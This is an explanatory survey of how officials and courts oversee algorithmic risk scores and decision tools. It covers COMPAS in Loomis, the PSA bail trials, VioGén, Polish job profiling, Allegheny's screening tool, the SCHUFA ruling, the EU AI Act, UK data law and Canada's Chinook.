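The best-known American ruling on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending on a scale of one to ten, and all three were high.

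The background report also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. But the prosecutor asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis received two sentences that together included six years of confinement.

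Loomis argued on appeal that the score had denied him due process. He said that he could not test its accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated the formula as a trade secret, that the score described groups although he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers behind the score and dispute the result, that the judge could weigh group data along with other evidence, and that the use of sex made the predictions more accurate.

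But the court ruled that judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups, not individuals, that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders too high, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

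Loomis's case is a reason to doubt that warnings can keep a score from determining a sentence. The judge had a written warning against using the score to decide whether to imprison Loomis, but he cited the score when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this because the judge later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but neither he nor anyone else could verify that, because he had already seen the score.

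The requirement of independent support also leaves room for the score to change the sentence. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years, and the same crime and record could have supported four years or eight. If a judge raised a sentence from four years to six because of a high score, the other factors would still support six. The permitted and prohibited uses overlap as well. Judges may consider the score when asking whether an offender is safe to supervise in the community, but may not let it determine whether he goes to prison. These are nearly the same question for a defendant who will get either probation or prison.

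The warnings also include no guidance on how to use a particular score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders does not learn whether a particular defendant's score of eight should be a six. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected high scores to keep making prison more likely, regardless of the ruling.

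Two justices agreed with the result but wanted more precision. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, though only the judge can tell which has happened. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least give an appeal court their reasoning to examine. She added that the court had refused to let the maker of COMPAS file a brief, then repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers.

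### The randomised trial in Dane County

An experiment can answer the question that the Loomis court settled by taking a judge's word. From 2017 until the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, withheld the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of cases from the judicial officers who held first hearings after arrest. In every case these judicial officers chose between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, they always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

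The scores changed some decisions, according to the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 58% received a signature bond when the score was hidden and 45% when it was visible. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But defendants behaved no differently. Across all scores, 28% of defendants whose scores were visible were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of those whose scores were hidden. There was also no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

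Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail may also have little effect on how defendants behave. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even with a perfect score, better decisions would have changed the outcome in few cases.

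*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests to compare a judge alone, a judge with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and the PSA alone. The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible, so most of the agreement would have occurred even if the judge had not seen the recommendation.

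Their counts also allow a rough estimate of influence, as defined earlier. When the recommendation was hidden, the judge set cash bail in 43% of cases where the PSA recommended it and 15% of those where it did not, a gap of 28 percentage points. Showing the recommendation widened the gap to 40 points (52% against 11%). If the recommendation affected all cases alike, its influence was about 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the outcome always follows it. By that measure, the judge was making deliberative use of the PSA.

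Whether the decisions got better is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two errors: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. The second number is unknown. But it equals everyone who would have behaved on a signature bond, minus those who received one and did behave. So:

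*errors = (signature bond, misbehaved) + (all who would have behaved) − (signature bond, behaved)*

Random assignment makes the middle term the same, on average, in both groups, so it cancels out in a comparison of the two. Suppose that per 1,000 cases, a judge without the score grants 700 signature bonds and 140 of those defendants misbehave. With the score, the judge grants 750 and 160 misbehave. The score therefore leads to 20 more errors of the first type and 30 fewer of the second, a net reduction of 10, although the total number of errors remains unknown.

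In the real data, the judge's error rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new crime or violent crime. The method gives only a range for the PSA alone, because the trial had no cases decided by the recommendation alone. Following the PSA would have meant cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge alone, and significantly more of that bail would have been unnecessary. When the researchers gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, it was also harsher than the judge. That result is weak evidence about current models, or about what any model would do with the whole file.

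Which system is better depends partly on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge alone does better than the PSA alone if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these values, the data do not show that either is better.

These comparisons rest on about 40% of the trial's cases. The original analysis is also limited because all its cases went to a single judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. A judge who sees the score in alternate cases may learn to guess it in the rest, which would make the score's measured influence too small.

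*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges in one US city were less accurate than the bail algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Dane County's judge may have been like that minority, or the PSA may be a weaker tool than the other city's algorithm. A defendant in either place gets one judge, and can infer little from the average about how well that judge will decide.

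### What the scores leave out

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, had very different starting conditions. Judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant, and their decisions were much harsher than the recommendations. The figures below combine the two kinds of disagreement that Ben-Michael and colleagues and Imai and colleagues report.

| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Utah |
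|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Basis for the decision | Hearing | Paper file |
| Usually harsher | Recommendation | Judge |
| Disagreement, recommendation hidden | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Disagreement, recommendation visible | 24.5% | 51.7% |

In both places, seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by about six percentage points. Utah judges still set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1% of all cases when they could see it, compared with 52.7% when they could not. Their disagreement protected the public if the advice was poor, but it meant the four counties got little benefit from the tool if the advice was good.

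Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change that. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only without bail, and those who would be rearrested only with it. Two people can have the same high score even though bail would deter only one of them. If only about 5% of defendants respond to bail, as in Dane County, bail makes no difference for most people with high scores.

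They found that whether Utah's judges did better with the PSA depended on how much weight each harm was given. The more harmful one considers cash bail, the better the recommendations look, since they led to less of it. An official who follows a risk score accepts somebody's judgment about how much each harm matters, perhaps without realizing it.

### Changing what officials care about

In 2011 Kentucky gave its risk scores more legal force. Judges had to consider them, and release without cash bail became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk unless the judge gave a reason. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only a little. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. Judges drifted back to their old habits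 over the following years, so an evaluation that stopped after a few months would have overstated the law's effect.

Stevenson compared periods before and after the law, so other changes in Kentucky could have affected the results. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also finds that the tools have had modest effects or none on bail and sentencing. It describes the Dane County study as the first field trial to randomise their use, so most of the older evidence comes from laboratory tasks and before-and-after comparisons.

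A recommendation can affect a judge's decision even if she learns nothing from the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation can point to it if the defendant is arrested again and she is blamed for releasing him.

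Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that shortly before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Wisconsin's written warnings would not help much, because they concern the accuracy of the score and these judges were apparently worried about the political risk to themselves.

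Scores may also alter how much weight people give to risk. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this in an experiment with 2,140 laypeople, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). Some participants decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans. Both decisions involve more than risk, since detention deprives people of liberty and a loan programme is meant to help applicants.

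In the bail task, participants who saw a risk assessment reacted more strongly to increases in the risk they perceived, and this shift raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. So a loan officer might judge an applicant's risk of default more accurately with a score and still make a worse decision, by giving that risk too much weight relative to the purpose of the loan. The participants were not officials, and their decisions had no real consequences for anyone they refused. Green and Chen's results show how a score can affect decisions, but an agency would have to check whether its own staff respond the same way.

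### Dutch experiments on stereotypes

Officials could also follow a score selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. Participants received a prediction about a person and other information that cast doubt on it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

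None of the three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, found automation bias. The second found selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person being assessed. It made no difference whether the advice came from a machine or an expert. Only the third experiment used civil servants, and they did not show selective adherence. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade over time.

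The study tests whether people trust a machine more than an expert who gives the same advice, so it would not detect over-reliance among participants who followed both too readily.

### Override rates in Spain and Poland

Outside experiments, the most commonly available figure is the share of cases in which staff changed the result. Spain's VioGén system estimates the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the software assigns one of several risk levels, which determines what protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The auditing organisation Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

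Poland's job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A clerk asked each person a set of questions, and software used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the system in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

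As the earlier example of the benefit office showed, such figures do not reveal how many errors staff caught. They do set a ceiling, because staff cannot correct more errors than they make changes:

*catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate*

If one Polish profile in ten was wrong, clerks corrected at most 5.8% of the errors. If VioGén's level was wrong in one case in five, Spanish officers corrected at most a quarter. Both error rates are assumptions, and these maximums would be higher if the systems were much more accurate. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted, in guidance that the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted in Loomis, that staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool could not take into account. That is about 17 times the rate at which Polish clerks disagreed with the profiles.

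VioGén's rule also means that its figure captures disagreement in only one direction. A woman whose danger the software underestimates may get more protection if an officer notices, but an officer who thinks the level is too high has no way to record that. Officials can also change a result less visibly, without an override, by adjusting the answers they enter until the software gives the result they want. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that some child-welfare workers have done this. A 95% acceptance rate could therefore include both officers who never questioned the software and officers who changed their answers to get a different result.

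### Why Allegheny's workers caught errors

In a rare case, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received scores known to be wrong. Since 2016, workers who answer the county's child-abuse hotline have used a screening tool that scores each referral from 1 to 20, based largely on county records. The score estimates how likely the county is to later remove the child from home. Workers use it when deciding whether to send an investigator, and for the highest scores they need a supervisor's approval not to send one.

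For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some incorrect scores, which created an accidental test of whether workers would notice errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had not been told which scores were wrong, so they must have relied on other information in the case.

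For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of the county's decisions and interviewed the workers. If the tool had decided alone, the share of Black children selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since choosing children at random would eliminate it, and the results on accuracy were more mixed. But the workers could explain that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they believed the tool got wrong.

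The hotline workers differed from the Polish clerks in several ways. They had heard the caller's account and could search the family's records, so they had evidence to check the score against. A low score for a family with a long history of serious reports would look odd. The clerks mostly had the same answers the software had already used. The hotline workers also had a reason to form their own view, because they were judging whether the child was in danger now, while the tool predicted a removal that might come much later. Overriding the score took effort, but the request went to a colleague who could approve it, whereas the Polish clerks feared displeasing a supervisor.

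None of these advantages is enough by itself. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also had information that the algorithm lacked, but most used it badly. Loomis's judge had a full background report and ample authority, but could not see how COMPAS had weighed the facts. Officials may also spot errors from a technical fault more easily than a score that is slightly too high for every poor family, because such a score never looks out of place. No study has yet varied information, authority and workload separately to see which matters most. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt a tool.

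### Language models in child welfare

Newer tools for caseworkers analyze case notes instead of predicting what a family will do. Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. Most families have a service plan that lists activities, such as a father learning to control his anger, and caseworkers write notes on every visit and call. The researchers had records of 720 families whose cases closed by June 2025. They ran Llama 3.1, a small language model, on the agency's own computers to keep the notes private.

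The model summarized each note and then labelled the summary yes or no for whether it showed work on a given activity. The lead researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 of the cases and labelled them by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency about ambiguous ones. The study measured agreement between the model and the researcher with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.604 for the shortest cases, 0.402 for long ones and 0.470 for the longest. If the model and the researcher each labelled half of the notes yes, those figures would mean they agreed on about 80%, 70% and 74% of the notes.

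The model thus did worse on the long cases that the agency most wanted to understand, which more often involved courts, children living away from home and several outside services. It also tended to report progress where the researcher saw none, and this tendency grew slightly with case length. Such errors are a problem because a false sign of progress gives nobody a reason to look at a family whose plan has stalled.

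Sometimes the plan was out of date. In one example, a parent is supposed to work on positive contact with a relative but is then placed under house arrest and cannot visit. The notes stop mentioning the activity, so a tool that tracks it can report only that nothing is happening. Moon and colleagues conclude that such a model could flag gaps in simpler cases but should not replace caseworkers' judgement. They tested it on past records, so the study does not show how staff would respond to its answers. A larger model might also label the notes better. Caseworkers could check an answer against their memory of the visit, but a manager using the answers to decide which of several hundred families to review could not.

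## Credit scores in Germany and the legal test of who decided

When staff almost always follow a score, as the Polish clerks did, a court may have to settle whether the staff or the software made the decision. The leading European ruling on this concerns a private credit agency and a refused loan, but its reasoning also applies to public offices.

### The woman who was refused a loan

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely a consumer is to pay. Its software places the person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as others in the group have. A lender turned down a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but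 refused to list the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

This defence mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. People who face such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If SCHUFA had only advised the lender, Article 22 did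 not apply to its score and it did not have to give OQ this information.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could already be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA's software produced that result automatically by evaluating personal data. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role" in whether the applicant got one.

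The CJEU applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, in which no person takes part. The actions of the lender's staff mattered only as evidence of how much the score counted. If a bank's loan officer almost never lent to anyone with a low score, the score would be an automated decision even if the officer was experienced and signed every refusal.

The CJEU said that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If scoring counted only as preparation for a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it had decided nothing. The lender might have to explain its refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ could have asked both without learning why she had been refused.

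Under the ruling, credit scores of this kind are lawful only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court was left to examine whether German law authorised them. It had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated only the use of scores, not their production.

### How much reliance is too much?

The CJEU set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and it took from the Wiesbaden court the finding that banks refuse "almost all" applicants with low scores. That finding measures how often the banks' decisions agree with the score. A bank might refuse almost all of these applicants without drawing strongly on the score, if their payslips and debts would have led it to refuse most of them anyway. To tell whether a bank draws strongly on the score, a court would need the kind of evidence an agency gets by withholding the score in a random sample of cases.

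How the ruling applies to a public body depends largely on who runs the software. If a national agency sends fraud scores to town councils, and the councils almost always stop the benefits of people with high scores, the arrangement closely resembles SCHUFA's, because the agency has the formula but the council signs the decision letter. If one agency does both, the gap that worried the CJEU is narrower, because the claimant can put all her questions to the same body. The court described the danger of circumvention in a situation with three parties, so a single agency could argue that the ruling covers only such cases.

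That argument would be weak, though, for an agency whose officers approve every recommendation. The claimant could reply that the recommendation was effectively the decision, or that nobody had really reviewed it. The ICO took the second view in 2019, when the GDPR still applied in Britain. According to Data Protection Report, it warned that a decision may be solely automated if reviewers routinely approve recommendations without genuinely assessing them, and it wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding one. The Polish clerks changed so few profiles that the profiles would probably count as decisions under the CJEU's reasoning.

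An agency in that position would need a law that authorises the automated decision. The other two exceptions rarely help, since a benefit is not a contract and a person who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. According to the CJEU, the authorising law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Without such a law, the agency has to make sure that its officers really decide. It should not set a quota of overrides, which would lower the agreement rate without making any decision better. Police scores such as Spain's VioGén come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

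### What the EU's AI Act counts as high-risk

Article 22 applies to decisions about particular people, so a court usually considers it after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems before anyone uses them. It classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Systems for purposes listed in the Act are *high-risk*. Governments may use them, but the systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

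Many of the listed purposes are government tasks, including assessing eligibility for public benefits, ranking emergency calls, evaluating the reliability of evidence, predicting reoffending, examining asylum and visa applications, and helping judges to research and apply the law. The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so Robodebt's fixed averaging formula would probably fall outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to such software.

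The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a promise of human review does not take a system off the high-risk list, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it to avoid the classification. The guidelines also treat several linked AI tools as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so an agency could not escape the rules by splitting a recommendation engine into separate modules. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026.

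Article 6(3) does contain an exemption, however. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act, shows that it covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
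- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as health, finances or reliability, so risk scores about individuals stay high-risk even when officials review them carefully.

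The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see its reasoning. A benefit agency that builds a tool for its own officers is the provider, so it makes the first judgement about whether the tool is exempt.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, shows where the line would fall in a benefit office:

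| What the tool does | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends granting or refusing unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags claims for a person to check for fraud | High-risk | A flag can delay or suspend a claim |
| Answers an officer's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers materially influence the decision |
| Answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age | Exempt | The officer must review the information |
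| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The officer must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Translates an application | Exempt | The translation does not decide eligibility |
| Suggests which office should handle the claim | Not on the list | It does not assess the claim |

Legal and factual questions are not always easy to separate. An officer who asks whether anything in the file suggests that the claimant cannot sit for long is asking about facts, but a wrong "no" could settle the claim as surely as bad legal advice. To address this, the Commission exempts factual answers and medical summaries only if the officer is required to look at the underlying information. The classification is made before the officer opens any files, so it depends on what the officer is supposed to do.

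### What human overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14, providers of systems that remain high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

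These requirements mostly concern what overseers *can* do. An officer with an override button and a morning's training may meet them on paper and still approve every draft. Neither article guarantees her enough time for each file or sets a minimum share of errors she must catch. A regulator might reasonably insist that overseeing a system "effectively" requires catching some of its errors, but the Act does not state this explicitly.

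The Act requires an actual check in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the authorities most likely to use such a system.

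Recital 61 of the AI Act goes further on courts than the Act's articles. It says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". It doesn't explain what "human-driven" means when a judge signs a machine's draft. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. The binding articles classify AI for judges as high-risk but don't forbid it, so Volokh's AI judge would face serious legal obstacles in Europe, but not an outright ban under the AI Act.

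### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Governments do not yet have to comply with most of this. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

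Older government systems have even more time to comply. The rules apply to a high-risk system already in service only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefit office could therefore keep using its current recommendation tool for more than three years before Article 14 applied to it, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

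The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. It also weakened a duty that bears on automation bias. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Compliance with the new duty is easier to show, but it is weaker evidence of what the staff know.

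### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act therefore makes human involvement the test, a question the CJEU largely avoided by treating the credit score itself as the decision. British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's ruling because it came after Brexit. But the ICO's draft guidance defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights, and a credit score could fit that definition.

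The Act also changed the rules for decisions that count as automated. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. An authority may now automate many significant decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations, offers human intervention and allows them to contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data, including the health data that largely makes up a disability claim. An office could automate such a claim only with the claimant's explicit consent or under a law that requires or authorises the decision and meets a test of substantial public interest.

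The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human *involvement* from human *intervention*. Involvement takes place while the decision is being made and helps determine whether the decision was automated. Intervention is a review that a person can request after an automated decision. An agency therefore cannot cite its appeals desk as evidence that an official made the original decision.

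The ICO's draft criteria for involvement, set out earlier, apply to every decision. Officials who only type in the data do not count as involved, and agencies should record what the human did. Agencies must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers may be unable to explain or challenge a complex profile. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager who reviews clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. That review is easy because anyone can read a clocking-in record, but a language model's reading of a 140-page file is much harder to check.

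The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year, with a statutory code to follow. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could loosen or tighten the test without a new statute.

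California's privacy regulations define human involvement more exactly. A human is involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews and analyses both the output and any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules do not cover public agencies, so they give a benefit claimant no rights against the state.

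### One missing hospital letter

All of these tests were written for scores and recommendations, and they are harder to apply to a summary. In the earlier disability claim, for example, an AI summary might recommend nothing but leave out the hospital letter about the claimant's spine, her best evidence. The officer might then refuse the claim without opening the file.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the claimant would have to argue that the summary was already a decision about her. She could say that it played a determining role, because no officer would have refused after reading the letter. But SCHUFA's score pointed towards an outcome, and the Wiesbaden court could note how often banks followed it. A summary doesn't point towards an outcome, so neither side can cite how often officers agreed with it. The claimant would need other evidence, such as a trial in which some officers decided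 from summaries and others from full files. A court might well conclude that the officer made the decision and made it badly.

The AI Act would probably exempt the summariser. In the Commission's draft example, the officer must review the relevant information in the medical reports, which the officer here did not do. Her failure to review them would not by itself make the system high-risk, because the classification depends on the system's intended use. The exemption would be much harder to defend if the agency's instructions told officers to rely on the summary alone, or if the summary also assessed whether the claimant could work. While the exemption holds, Article 14 does not apply, so it does not require the agency to warn the officer about automation bias.

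The outcome of the British test depends on how one reads the ICO's criterion that reviewers take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based". If this means only the summary, the officer passes, because she considered everything in it. The better reading also includes the letter, because a reviewer who sees only what the machine selected cannot tell whether it selected well. Even this reading has an odd result, because the claimant gets the Act's safeguards only if the officer's involvement was not meaningful, which makes the refusal automated. Otherwise, the claimant has to rely on ordinary appeal rights and may never learn that a machine chose what the officer read.

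California's definition gives the clearest answer. The officer did not review the hospital letter, which was relevant information, so there was no human involvement under that definition. A private company that decided on a loan this way would have to treat the decision as automated. Canada's federal directive, which does bind government departments, is simpler because it covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it.

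## Canada's visa software and the officer who signs

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps its files in a database called the Global Case Management System. Officers handling visitor visas, study permits or work permits have to click through many screens, which can load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. In March 2018 the department introduced Chinook, a tool its employees had built in Microsoft Excel, to reduce the time officers spent waiting. Refused applicants have since asked Canada's Federal Court several times to find that Chinook did more than save time.

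### What Chinook does

Chinook takes applicants' details from the database and puts them in a table, with columns for facts such as age and marital status, so an officer can work through many applications in one window. Officers review files in one module and make decisions in another, which offers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. The decision and reasons then go back into the database. Chinook also displays officers' temporary working notes and "risk indicators", which warn officers about trends the department has noticed. Keywords mark applications that may need a quick answer, such as one from a wedding guest.

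The government says in IRCC's *Processing aids* that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions and contains no AI. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, adds that officers review applications as thoroughly as before. According to a court affidavit quoted by Meurrens on Immigration, officers who open Chinook see a message that the tool does not replace reviewing documents. They are also told to write their own note if the standard refusal does not reflect their reasons.

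Critics reply that a tool can influence decisions without recommending any. The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) argues that refusal templates, case summaries and platforms such as Chinook shape how officers see information. A four-page explanation of a career change doesn't fit in a column the way age and marital status do. An officer who works through dozens of similar rows may also start to see a type of applicant instead of a person. The templates may matter most, because officers have to give reasons when they refuse an application but not when they approve one, and ready-made reasons remove most of that extra work.

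IRCC reports that Chinook lets offices process up to 35% more applications. With the same staff hours, a 35% increase would cut the average time per file by about 26%. Applicants may lose a good deal if officers used to spend that time reading their files, but nothing if they spent it waiting for screens to load. In its briefing, the department attributes the increase to both faster systems and "shorter review time per application". IRCC could test whether Chinook changes decisions by having officers process a random sample of files without it.

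### Tools that sort and approve applications

Chinook is separate from the department's automated systems, which do make some decisions. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists triage tools, which assign files to officers, and others that approve part or all of an application:

| Tool | What it does | Where its rules come from | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook | Displays files and offers standard refusal reasons | It applies none | An officer |
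| Eligibility tool for overseas visitor visas | Approves the eligibility of routine applicants | Officers and advanced analytics | An officer, who also checks admissibility |
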